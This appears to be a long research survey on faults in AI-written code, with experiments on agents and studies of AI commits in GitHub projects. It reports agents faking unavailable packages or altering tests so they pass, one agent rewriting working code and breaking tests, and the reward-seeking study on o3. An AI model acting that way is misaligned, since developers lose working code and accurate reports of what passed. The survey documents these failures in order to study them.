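The missing values explain why the agents could not do the work, but the tendency to guess depends heavily on the model. When all eight values were removed, Claude Opus reported that it was blocked in 8 of 8 trials, Claude Fable in 6 of 8, Claude Sonnet in 2 of 8, Claude Haiku in 1 of 8, GPT-5 in 0 of 8 and GLM-5.2 in 0 of 6. Haiku created the missing files itself in three trials.

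These tasks are harder than ordinary programming in that the agents could not have found the values by searching, because the values were arbitrary and no longer available. In ordinary programming, agents can usually look up the name of an environment variable.

### Why more context can help or hurt

Showing a model more of the project helps if the extra files contain the names it needs. Files that are only similar to the code being written contain other names, which the model may copy or imitate. Suppose a model is writing the worker that fetches websites, and a search for similar code returns a program that sends email and reads `SMTP_TIMEOUT`. The model might reasonably write `HTTP_TIMEOUT`. The correct name, `REQUEST_TIMEOUT`, is in a short settings file that shares few words with the worker, so the search ranks it low.

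Gu, Jiang and Li (2025), in *What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?*, measured these effects separately on two benchmarks. Code from around the place being edited improved the results, as did information about the available functions. Similar code from elsewhere often made them worse, by up to 15%. The patchwork study found a similar pattern, with no undeclared variables when the prompt contained the files involved in the task and six when it contained similar files. Similar code may also explain the tasks that GPT-3.5-Turbo lost in Zhang and colleagues' test, since that search also selected passages by similarity.

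Irrelevant text does less harm if the agent can ignore it. In small trials by Mohammadi and colleagues, adding unrelated documents to a project did not lower the success rate. Claude succeeded in 2 of 3 attempts, as before, and Codex in 3 of 3. But when the researchers put unrelated code inside the files the agents had to edit, Claude succeeded in 1 of 6 attempts and Codex in 2 of 6.

A list of every method in the project would have shown Qwen that `getErrorCode()` does not exist. But *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* found that the model rarely needed such details, and that including them crowded out information it did use.

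### Sessions that start from nothing

A new session normally begins without the conversation from the last one, so the agent has the project's files and any notes, but not the reasons for earlier choices or the names it considered and rejected. Rhizome Lab blamed this for the inconsistencies between Moss's commands, but it inferred the cause from the finished code.

Forgetting within a session seems to be a smaller problem. Mohammadi and colleagues gave an agent 16 rules, then up to 96 unrelated tasks, one at a time. In all seven trials, the agent obeyed every rule to the end, through about 140,000 tokens.

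Dividing work among several agents may be riskier than giving it all to one. When Codex split a tightly connected task among several helper agents, it succeeded in 2 of 6 attempts, compared with 3 of 3 when a single agent did everything. For a set of independent repairs, both arrangements succeeded every time. We would expect this pattern if helpers make incompatible choices, but with so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap this large in the connected task about one time in eight.

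A mistake can also outlast the session that produced it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of twenty requests taken from the histories of real projects. The agents could handle most of the requests individually but completed only about half of the chains. The researchers attribute this to unnoticed mistakes that later work builds on. Code that had passed verification was nearly as good a starting point as human code. Similarly, if an earlier session chose the wrong name for a variable, an agent that searches the project for the name will find the wrong one.

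Lost memory doesn't explain every mix-up. DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026) describes agents that misread databases they designed themselves. In its example, each ticket has a `firestore_id` and a `jira_id`, and the agent passes the first to a function that needs the second.

### Instructions that have gone out of date

Many developers try to make up for the agent's lack of memory with an instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the agent reads at the start of every session. These files go out of date, and Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of them had not changed since their first commit. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes agent-generated files that nobody reviewed and files that contradict themselves.

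In October 2026, Xu and Wu tested models on 40 Python projects whose instruction files contradicted the existing code. Each project had three to eight working modules and passing tests, and adding a feature required four or five choices between two conventions, such as `print` or `logging` for status messages. The researchers varied which convention the file specified so that a model's general preference, such as one for `logging`, would not favour either the file or the code.

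Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each worked on every project twice in two conditions, for a total of 320 runs. In one condition, the user's personal instruction file contained an extra sentence telling the agent to follow the existing code wherever documentation and code disagreed, and to list the disagreements in its final reply.

| | Claude Code, without the sentence | Claude Code, with it | Codex CLI, without the sentence | Codex CLI, with it |
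|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of all choices followed the outdated file, 4.2% followed the code, and the rest matched neither. With the sentence, 91.4% followed the code. Claude Code had clearly detected the conflicts even without the sentence, because it mentioned them in almost every reply, but it still followed the file. Codex CLI changed working code to match the file in 20 of its runs without the sentence, a quarter of the total. Those runs removed a median of 198 existing lines, and 17 of them broke the project's original tests.

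Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to how each source reaches the model. The agent software delivers the instruction file as part of the user's message, and Claude Code adds a note that the model must follow it exactly. Code arrives as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that a command hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent.

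The results fit this explanation but don't rule out others. The added sentence is an instruction to follow the code, so an agent that only does as it is told would respond in the same way. A better test would put the same outdated line in the instruction file in some runs and in an ordinary project file in others. The experiment also covers only cases in which the instruction file is wrong. If a team had decided to move from `print` to `logging` and had updated the instruction file before the code, the added sentence would make agents keep writing `print`.

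An outdated standards file can be worse than none. In one experiment, agents without a written standard followed the code's good practice in 33% of decisions. When they were given a standard that required the worse practice, that fell to zero.

### Unclear requirements

A request such as "Add a time limit" doesn't specify the setting's name, source, unit or default. A programmer might ask what the team prefers, but in *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, agents such as Claude Code asked a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. It is unknown how many of the other turns needed one. Training may contribute. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning makes models less willing to leave a question unanswered, even when it has no answer.

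*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,120 pieces of generated code. Like Zhang and colleagues, it found that conflicts with the request were the most common kind of hallucination. In a preliminary experiment, having the model refine the requirements before writing code reduced these conflicts.

However, many such conflicts occur even when the request is clear. One of Zhang and colleagues' tasks asked for a function that handles both `Time` and `LocalTime` values, and PanGu-α ignored `LocalTime`. The database study *Safe by Accident* found that stating the connection mode in the prompt made no significant difference to the code that local models wrote. Clearer requests can prevent some wrong choices, but only if the model uses the information in them.

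### Does training on tests encourage silent fallbacks?

Companies train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program runs tests on the result, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The LessWrong forum post *beware llms pathological guardrailing* argues, without offering data, that this teaches models to hide failures. In its example, a function looks up a number in a database and returns 0 if anything goes wrong. The program keeps running and may pass a test that it would have failed by crashing. But if the number is a price, a lost connection sets the price to 0.

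Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, proposes a similar hypothesis about human feedback, since people who rate code probably dislike a crash more than a slightly wrong result. Parris ran an automatic scanner on 955 files linked to AI agents and 955 human files of similar size in the same languages. The check for overly broad error handling failed 263 times in the AI files and 185 times in the human ones. Checks for scattered fallbacks failed about equally often, 33 and 35 times. The comparison therefore supports the suspicion about error handling but not the one about fallbacks. It also can't show that training is the cause, so Parris suggests comparing the same model before and after training on human feedback.

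There is better evidence that training can make a model's style depend on what it thinks will score well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied four stages in the training of OpenAI's o3. They trained copies of the model on invented documents about what the grader and users each prefer. One pair of copies, for example, learned opposite accounts of who likes defensive code, which guards against unlikely errors. Averaged over three style features, later stages of o3 followed the grader's supposed preferences over the users' more strongly than earlier ones did. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on longer agentic ones. The documents were fictional, so the study does not show that real graders favour defensive code.

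*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) directly studied imperfect rewards by training a model with tests known to accept some wrong programs. The amount of wrong code that earned a reward stayed flat during training. However, the tasks were short functions, and the study counted wrong answers in general rather than hidden errors specifically.

Code from models trained to pass tests can still be poor in ways the tests don't measure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, cites an experiment in which 36.6% of the correct programs from a model trained only for correctness were slow, compared with 15.0% under a method that accounted for performance. Rewarding only quality also fails, because models learn to produce empty code, which has no faults to find. The review found no well-documented study that had used readability or maintainability as a reward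 and then measured the result independently.

The instructions an agent receives can have a similar effect without further training. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested agents on projects that needed a package they could not obtain, for example because it was on a private server. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake replacement or changed the tests. Qwen3.5 Plus, running in a tool called SetupX, did this in all 16 runs. When told not to in the prompt, it still did so in 15 of 24 runs.

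Matter then built a simpler agent with a direct rule against fakes and a clear way to stop and report the problem. In 16 runs with Qwen3.5 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent never cheated. In another existing tool, Repo2Run, the same remedy worked only after Matter also replaced the prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing tests.

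## How many problems do AI-written commits bring into real projects?

Experiments on chosen tasks can isolate the cause of an error, but they can't show how often errors reach software that people use. Researchers can count these errors in public GitHub repositories, because Git, the program that records commits, preserves the code before and after every change. They first have to find the commits that an AI wrote, then work out which problems each one added.

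### Recognising an AI's commits

Git stores an author's name, an email address and a message with each commit, and coding tools often leave their own names there. Claude Code normally adds a line like this to its messages:

```
Co-authored-by: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

Liu and colleagues searched for such lines, and for tools' names among the authors, email addresses and accounts that uploaded the code. They found 587,118 candidate repositories through GitHub's public record of uploads from January 2024 to March 2026. They kept those with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks) and searched the full history of each. They then narrowed the search to Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and to the five tools with more than 10,000 commits each: GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin. This left 302,579 commits in 6,299 repositories.

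Two of the researchers tried to check 100 commits by hand and confirmed the AI tool in all 99 that were still available. They relied on the same names and messages as the automatic search, so the check shows only that the search read these labels correctly. It doesn't show how much of the code the AI wrote, since a person may have edited it before committing. The labels rarely name the model, but about half of the commits were less than three months old when the study ended, so models from late 2025 and early 2026 probably wrote much of the code.

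Some labels are false. Git does not authenticate them, and anyone can write any co-author line, as *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out. In April 2026, Microsoft changed a default in its editor VS Code, which then credited Copilot even on commits written without it. Microsoft reversed the change after developers noticed, according to It's FOSS. Liu and colleagues' data end in March, before this happened.

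### AI-written code without a label

Missing labels are a bigger problem than false ones. Developers can turn off the co-author line, and some projects have instruction files that forbid agents to sign their commits. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) describe such files in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*. In more than 40% of the projects where they found some trace of a coding agent, such as a `CLAUDE.md` file, the commits showed none. These projects may use an agent every day or may have tried one once.

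Labels can also disappear by accident. When a team "squashes" a pull request, Git combines its commits into one with a new message, and the co-author lines may be lost. As a result, very few commits are labelled as the work of OpenAI's Codex. Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 Codex commits in a collection of public code from October 2025 (*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, 2026), while AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests, contains 814,522 by Codex from December 2024 to July 2025. For Claude Code, the same two collections contain 850,157 commits and 5,137 pull requests. Squashing is probably why Codex is not among the five tools that Liu and colleagues studied.

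The number of commits found also depends on which label researchers search for. If Khosravani and Mockus had searched only for Claude's email address as the author, they would have found 28,154 of the 850,157 commits, or 3.3%.

Researchers can't yet reliably recognise AI-written commits by their style. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, hid the labels on commits from 1,226 repositories and trained programs to pick out the agents' work. Most of the useful clues came from the length of the commit message and the size of the change. The typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a person's. But agents had written only 5.9% of the commits in the test, and even with the best program, only one in three of the flagged commits was an agent's work.

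Labelled work may also differ from unlabelled work. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) counted 27,842 "silent" pull requests by agents and 10,779 that disclosed the agent. Projects merged 87.4% of the silent pull requests and 76.3% of the disclosed ones. A count based on labels therefore may not apply to AI-written code that developers did not disclose.

### Comparing the code before and after

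A scan of a whole project would mix an AI's mistakes with everyone else's. To separate them, Liu and colleagues examined each source file that a commit changed in four steps:

1. Run the same static analysis tools on the file as it was just before the commit and just after it.
2. Pair up warnings that have the same rule and message and are on the same line or a nearby one. These are old issues that may have moved.
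3. Count an unpaired warning in the new version as introduced, provided that the commit changed that line.
4. Count an unpaired warning in the old version as fixed.

Suppose a commit adds some code and deletes two import lines, one for `json`, which the file never uses, and one for `os`, which it still needs.

| Warning | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused import `json` | Line 3 | None | Fixed |
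| Overly broad error handling | Line 40 | Line 44 | Old issue that moved |
| Undefined name `cache` | None | Line 42, which is new | Introduced |
| Undefined name `os` | None | Line 60, which is unchanged | Not counted |

The last row is a serious mistake because the program will now fail at line 60, but the method misses it because the commit did not change that line. For the same reason, it misses a commit that renames a function in one file and breaks the calls to it in another. Liu and colleagues also left out configuration files, tests and documentation, so a service whose server, worker and manual use three different names for the same time limit could have no issues by this count.

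The method can also overcount. If a commit moves a function with a smell to another file, the method counts the smell as fixed in the old file and introduced in the new one.

### What the comparison found

Of the 302,579 commits, 27,677 (9.1%) introduced at least one issue. The last two columns of the table follow from the published counts.

| Kind of issue | Issues | Share of issues | Commits affected | Share of all commits | Issues per affected commit |
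|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 | 8.5% | 16.8 |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 | 0.5% | 17.5 |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 | 1.7% | 4.4 |
| All | 484,366 | 100% | 27,677 | 9.1% | 17.5 |

Correctness issues are the most likely to make a program fail. Only about one commit in 183 had any, but those commits averaged 17.5 each. Most of these issues are undefined names, and Pylint reports an undefined name every time the code uses it. If a commit leaves out one import and uses the package twenty times, Pylint reports twenty issues, which a programmer can fix with one line. The number of separate mistakes must be far below 28,931, though nobody has counted them.

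The most common smell, with 41,374 cases, was overly broad error handling, as in ArchiveBox. Security issues ranged from risky habits to flaws that attackers could exploit. In Microsoft's Data Formulator, Copilot wrote a database query that inserted a user-supplied table name unchanged, so a user could have added their own commands. The code stayed in the project for several weeks.

### An undefined name in Firecrawl

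Firecrawl is a popular tool for extracting text from websites. In 2025, the coding agent Devin changed one of its Python functions, shown here in shortened form:

```python
async def generate_llms_text(self, url, *, show_full_text=None):
    response = await self.async_generate_llms_text(
        url,
        show_full_text=show_full_text,
        cache=cache,
    )
```

The function takes `url` and `show_full_text` as arguments and passes them on. It also passes on `cache`, which is neither an argument nor defined inside the function. The file still loads normally, but any call that reaches the line using `cache` stops with a `NameError`.

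Devin's commit was itself meant to reverse accidental changes to how the code handled `cache`, according to its title. The line looks natural because it follows the pattern of the line above it, and a reader has to go back to the top of the function to see the mistake. Pylint can detect it. A maintainer removed the argument 42 days later.

### False alarms and fixes

Static analysis tools sometimes flag code that is fine. Liu and colleagues checked 99 of the reported issues by hand and judged 85 (85.9%) to be real. If that share held for all 484,366 issues, about 416,000 would be real. With a random sample of this size, the true share could reasonably lie anywhere between 78% and 91%. Correctness issues make up only 6% of the total, so a sample of 99 would contain about six, too few to estimate how often those warnings are right. The check covered only reported issues, so it can't show how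 many the tools missed.

AI-written commits also fixed 439,817 code smells while introducing 432,748, a net reduction of 7,069. That difference is very small relative to the totals, and the method is slightly biased towards fixes, because an issue counts as introduced only on a changed line but can count as fixed anywhere in the file, so it is safer to say that fixes and new smells roughly balanced.

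The commits introduced more correctness and security issues than they fixed, about 1.5 times as many for security. Liu and colleagues suggest that these problems require a deeper understanding of the program. But the correctness result may have a simpler explanation. A project that people use has plenty of unused variables for an AI to tidy up but few undefined names, because someone usually fixes those once they crash the program. Almost any new code, whoever wrote it, would then add more correctness issues than it removed.

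The 9.1% figure also doesn't show whether AI tools do better or worse than people. Liu and colleagues left out a human baseline because unlabeled commits may contain AI-written code.

### Differences between tools

| Tool | Commits | Commits with at least one issue | Issues per commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 118,012 | 7.5% | 1.30 |
| Devin | 14,302 | 9.4% | 0.89 |
| Cursor | 19,587 | 10.9% | 1.59 |
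| Claude | 138,249 | 11.5% | 1.95 |
| Gemini | 12,429 | 14.8% | 1.39 |

(The percentages imply about 30,000 affected commits in total, somewhat more than the 27,677 that the study reports.)

The ranking of the AI tools depends on the measure. Copilot has the lowest share of commits with an issue and Gemini has the highest, but Devin has the fewest issues per commit and Claude has the most.

Neither measure adjusts for commit size. In Horikawa and colleagues' data, the median Claude Code commit changed 60 lines and the median Copilot commit changed 26, so Claude had more lines in which to make a mistake. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) did adjust for size in *Beyond Bug Fixes*. They ran the analysis tool SonarQube before and after 1,210 bug fixes that projects had accepted from five agents. The raw issue counts varied widely, partly because a single Cursor pull request had 233 issues. Per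 thousand changed lines, most agents differed little and the differences were not statistically significant, although Cursor's median was still higher.

People also give the tools different work, and even a single tool's work varies with how people use it. Among the changes by Devin that Khosravani and Mockus could classify, new features made up 45% of pull requests and 21% of direct commits, while fixes made up 27% of pull requests and 46% of direct commits. A developer who switched from Gemini to Copilot because of the table could easily see no improvement.

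### How many issues remain?

Liu and colleagues checked whether each issue was still present in the latest version of its project. They matched issues by rule and surrounding code, since line numbers change. Of the 464,900 issues they could follow, 105,364 (22.7%) were still there.

| Age of the issue | Still present |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 19.4% |
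| More than 9 months | 22.8% |

The table doesn't show older issues surviving less often than newer ones, as they would if developers removed issues at a steady pace. Most issues that disappear seem to do so within three months, and the rest can last a long time. In December 2024, Devin added a web request without a time limit to a search tool for the agent framework CrewAI, and the request still had no limit when the study ended.

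An issue counts as gone if someone deletes or completely rewrites the file, so an issue that disappears may not have been fixed deliberately. Liu and colleagues also searched every branch, the parallel versions in which developers prepare changes, so some issues may never have reached the main version.

The hand check gives another reason to doubt the 22.7%. The automatic method classified a reasonable 84.8% of the sampled issues correctly, but the published accuracy figures imply that 48 of the 99 issues had survived. That is more than twice the overall rate, and the gap is too large to be chance if the issues were independent. Perhaps many of the sampled issues came from the same few commits.

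Such clustering can change a study's conclusion. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked 854,139 lines of code in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. When they treated every line as independent, they found in 15 of 22 analyses that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code. That number fell to 3 when they accounted for lines from the same repository being related.

### What happens to agents' pull requests?

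Agents can also be judged by how often projects accept their work. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, examined 33,596 pull requests from AIDev, all in projects with more than 100 stars. The projects had merged 24,014 of them (71.48%) into their code. The merge rate was 82.59% for Codex, 65.22% for Cursor, 59.04% for Claude Code, 53.76% for Devin and 43.04% for Copilot. The overall figure mostly reflects Codex, which wrote almost two thirds of the pull requests.

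| Task | All five agents | Codex | Devin | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 84% | 92% | 71% | 61% |
| Automatic testing setup | 79% | 86% | 61% | 63% |
| Build files | 74% | 87% | 58% | 50% |
| New features | 71% | 81% | 54% | 38% |
| Bug fixes | 64% | 82% | 43% | 42% |
| Performance | 55% | 68% | 35% | 27% |

(The figure for new features across all agents follows from the rates for each agent.)

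Projects accepted documentation changes most readily and performance improvements least. But the agent mattered at least as much as the task: projects accepted Codex's bug fixes more often than Copilot's documentation. Merged pull requests tended to be smaller and to fail fewer automatic checks. Each additional failed check lowered the odds of a merge by about 15%.

The researchers randomly sampled 600 rejected pull requests to find out why projects had turned them down, and 562 of these were still available to read.

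| Reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No meaningful response from a person | 228 |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 |
| Failed automatic builds or tests | 99 |
| Unwanted feature | 24 |
| Incorrect code | 19 |
| Incomplete code | 15 |
| Setup or trial content only | 13 |
| Agent did not follow the reviewer's instructions | 9 |
| Misunderstood task, licence problem or wrong branch | 13 |

Faulty code, including failed builds and tests, accounts for 133 of the 562 rejections (24%). In most of the others, nobody had properly looked at the code or the project had no use for it. Some were never meant to be merged, such as those with "testing DO NOT MERGE" in the title.

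In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) studied only pull requests that a person had commented on. Of the 353 rejections in their sample, 35.7% were clear failures by the agent, 31.2% had procedural reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason. So even when a person had commented, a rejection usually wasn't clear evidence of bad code.

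### Why merging is a weak measure of quality

Merge rates depend partly on when an agent opens its pull request. Codex usually works in private and submits a finished change, while Copilot opens a draft and revises it in public, so its abandoned attempts lower its rate. Robbes and colleagues cite October 2025 merge rates of 86.6% for Codex and 63.2% for Copilot. Excluding drafts raises Copilot's rate to 93.1%.

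A merge doesn't prove that anyone examined the code either. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the average project merged 34.5% of its agents' pull requests without human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that other AI tools were the only reviewers for 57.63% of the agents' pull requests that were reviewed. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), the same account submitted and merged 77.51% of agents' successful pull requests. Some of this code may have had more scrutiny than these figures suggest, because a developer can read a change without commenting and may have checked it before submitting it.

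People sometimes repair the code before they accept it, but a merge rate counts repaired and unrepaired code equally as successes. Of the 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues read, 28 included corrections by a reviewer, another 28 were merged after the agent responded to feedback, and 288 (79.1%) had no visible correction of either kind.

Accepted code can still contain faults that a routine check would find. Of the 1,210 merged bug fixes that Cynthia and colleagues scanned, 190 (15.7%) introduced at least one issue. As in the larger study, about 89% of the issues were code smells. SonarQube classified 48 as bugs, and 23 of those were function calls with the wrong number of arguments, which normally stop a Python program when it reaches the call. Claude Code wrote 16 of the 23, although it produced only 15 of the pull requests.

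## Is AI-written code worse than human-written code?

Human programmers also call functions with the wrong number of arguments, so a count of faults in AI-written code means little unless faults in comparable human code are counted the same way. Researchers and companies have published several such comparisons. Some found less than half as many faults in AI-written code as in human code, while others found at least 1.6 times as many.

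### What a fair comparison needs

- Both sides need the same task. Code that handles logins has more chances to be insecure than code that formats dates.
- The pieces of code should be of similar size, because longer code has more room for faults.
- Researchers need to know who wrote each piece. If an AI wrote some of the "human" code, the two groups will look more alike than they are.
- The same detector should check both sides with the same rules.
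- Researchers should count issues per line as well as per change.

These invented numbers show why both counts matter:

| Pull request | Lines changed | Issues | Issues per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 500 | 10 | 20 |
| Human-written | 200 | 6 | 30 |

The AI's pull request has 1.7 times as many issues but a third fewer per line. A reviewer who has to work through the whole change will care about the total of ten issues. The rate per line is a better guide if the extra lines add functionality. If both pull requests do the same job, the longer one has a lower rate only because it uses more lines.

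### The same functions, written by people and by models

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (September 2026), Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo published the largest comparison of human and AI-written code for the same tasks. They took 787,562 Python, Java and C functions from about 34,000 public repositories, gave three models each function's description, name and arguments, and had them write the rest. The models were DeepSeek-Coder 33B, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and an OpenAI model, which was GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java and gpt-oss-20B for C.

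Pylint checked the Python code for quality problems, PMD checked the Java, and Clang-Tidy checked the C. Semgrep checked the code in all three languages for security problems. The paper calls the quality problems "defects", but many are code smells, such as unused function arguments.

| Language | Author | Functions with a quality warning | Quality warnings per 1,000 lines | Functions with a security warning | Security warnings per 1,000 lines |
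|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Human | 55.5% | 119 | 5.6% | 7.1 |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.7% | 96 | 8.0% | 20.8 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder | 61.0% | 214 | 8.0% | 26.7 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.5% | 286 | 5.7% | 17.0 |
| Java | Human | 34.3% | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7 |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% | 82 | 8.2% | 15.2 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder | 69.9% | 170 | 19.6% | 53.8 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder | 27.2% | 83 | 6.1% | 14.3 |
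| C | Human | 45.9% | 32 | 8.9% | 8.2 |
| | gpt-oss-20B | 42.4% | 49 | 9.4% | 12.4 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder | 49.3% | 162 | 9.1% | 29.1 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder | 46.0% | 81 | 6.7% | 12.6 |

(The rates per line are estimates from the published totals, the average function lengths and the number of usable functions. They are least reliable for DeepSeek-Coder, which often wrote extra classes that the average length may leave out.)

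Several of the rankings change depending on whether one counts functions with warnings or warnings per line. Qwen's Java functions were the least likely to have a quality warning, but they had more warnings per line than the human ones. The same is true of gpt-oss in C. This is because the models' functions were much shorter. Human functions averaged 12.8 lines in Python, 14.1 in Java and 26.4 in C, while the models' functions averaged 6.6, 7.8 and 11.4.

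GPT-3.5's Python is the only AI code in the table with fewer quality warnings per line than the human code, and a single Pylint rule accounts for this. Python programmers start a name with an underscore to mark it as internal to a class, and the rule flags code outside the class that uses such a name. Experienced programmers often write such code on purpose. The rule produced 202,259 of the 429,247 warnings about human Python code. Without those warnings, the human rate falls from 119 to about 63 per 1,000 lines, while GPT-3.5's falls only from 96 to 93.

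Counting warnings per line is also biased against short functions, because an unused argument produces one warning whether the function has five lines or fifty. Unused arguments were the models' most common fault in Python, with 213,264 cases for Qwen and about 27,000 for the human programmers. The prompt fixed the arguments, and a short description alone may not have given a model enough information to tell what some of them were for.

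Nobody tested whether the functions worked. Improta and colleagues believe the models' functions are short partly because they leave out error handling and unusual cases. If so, the AI code has fewer places for faults because it does less.

### The reversal in C

In Python and Java, all three models wrote more functions with security warnings than people did. The gap was widest for DeepSeek-Coder in Java, although 62% of its warnings there concerned leftover debugging code or sensitive information in logs. In C, the result depends on the severity of the warnings. Human code had the most high-severity ones:

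| Author of the C code | High-severity warnings | Per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 13,565 | 1.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 5,941 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 6,580 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 11,491 | 6.7 |

Most of the difference comes from buffer overflows, in which a program copies more data into a block of memory than the block can hold:

```c
char name[16];
strcpy(name, input);
```

If `input` is longer than 15 characters, the second line overwrites whatever comes after `name` in memory, and an attacker may be able to exploit this. Languages such as Python and Java normally prevent such overwrites. Half of the security warnings about human C code were of this kind. There were 29,164 of them, compared with 22,454 for gpt-oss and 14,231 for Qwen.

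Other weaknesses were more common in the models' C code. One is a race condition in which a program checks a file, but another program swaps the file before the first one opens it. Semgrep flagged 3,089 of these in the human code and between 3,739 and 6,593 in each model's code.

The reversal is much weaker when measured per line. Only gpt-oss then has a lower rate of high-severity warnings than the human programmers, and all three models have a higher rate of buffer overflows. Counting per function is still reasonable here, because each pair of functions was meant to do the same job. But this assumes that the short functions actually do that job, which the study didn't check.

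### An earlier version and a newer model

The Python and Java results first appeared in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), a paper for the software reliability conference ISSRE. It uses the same functions and models as the later study, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

Cotroneo and colleagues average the quality warnings across the three models. The average model had about 4,000 fewer faulty functions than the human programmers in Python and about 22,000 more in Java. The models varied widely in Java, where Qwen had about 16,000 fewer faulty functions than the human programmers and DeepSeek-Coder had more than twice as many as they did.

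These models are all old or small by current standards, so Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 of the tasks.

| Language | Quality warnings: human | Quality warnings: Claude | Security warnings: human | Security warnings: Claude | High severity: human | High severity: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 62.0% | 63.0% | 15.5% | 28.0% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
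| Java | 57.5% | 64.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| C | 72.0% | 68.5% | 40.0% | 46.5% | 15.0% | 14.0% |

(Shares of functions with at least one warning of each kind.)

Claude's functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java and about four fifths as long in C. Its code had 933 quality warnings in total, compared with 947 for the human code, and did not tend to leave arguments unused as the older models' code did. Claude's code was less secure, but the difference was clear only in Python, where it had 26 warnings about command injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a system command, compared with 8 in the human code.

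Each of the 600 tasks came from a set in which at least two of the older models had made the same type of mistake. This selection makes the rates in the table higher than they would be in ordinary code. It also biases the comparison against Claude if newer models tend to make mistakes in the same places as older ones.

### AI code that people kept

Code in a real project has usually been through a programmer's hands. In March 2026, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, compared AI and human code that projects had actually kept. Their method had four steps:

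1. Search GitHub for code comments up to the end of 2025 that mention an AI tool, such as "by ChatGPT".
2. Use rules and a language model to discard comments about something else, such as a program that sends requests to ChatGPT.
3. Work out which function or file each remaining comment describes.
4. Find up to two pieces of human code in the same project and language, in a nearby folder and, where possible, within 20% of the same length. The human code had to come from before the project's first known AI commit.

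This matched 36,855 functions and other small pieces of code and 7,471 whole files. The researchers checked 100 functions and 100 files by hand and agreed that the comments described 98 of the files and 87 of the functions as AI-generated, so about one function in eight was mislabelled.

GitHub's analysis tool CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI-written code, 26% fewer than the 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human-written code. Mislabelling probably makes this gap look smaller than it is. If 13% of the lines labelled as AI-written were ordinary human code, the rest would have about 9.5 alerts per 1,000 lines.

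Many of the alerts are minor. Unused variables and code that never runs made up 51.0% of the alerts about human code and 44.6% of those about AI code. Without them, human code would have about 6.6 alerts per 1,000 lines and AI code about 5.6, a difference of 16%. The human code is older by design, and unused variables tend to accumulate as people edit a program, so age may explain some of the gap. High-severity alerts were equally common in human and AI code, at about 0.5 per 1,000 lines.

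AI code had more high-severity alerts than human code in C and fewer in Python and Java, the opposite of the benchmark's results. Counting per line in both studies brings the C results closer together, because two of the benchmark's three models then have higher rates than the human programmers. It widens the disagreement for Python and Java.

Mao and colleagues suggest that developers reviewed and refined the AI code before committing it, which would have removed some of its faults. The results are consistent with this, but the researchers didn't observe any reviews. The AI code in the sample comes from developers who credited an AI in a comment, and those developers may be more careful than most. Most of the credited code came from ChatGPT, so the results may not apply to coding agents.

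### Clean code that gives wrong answers

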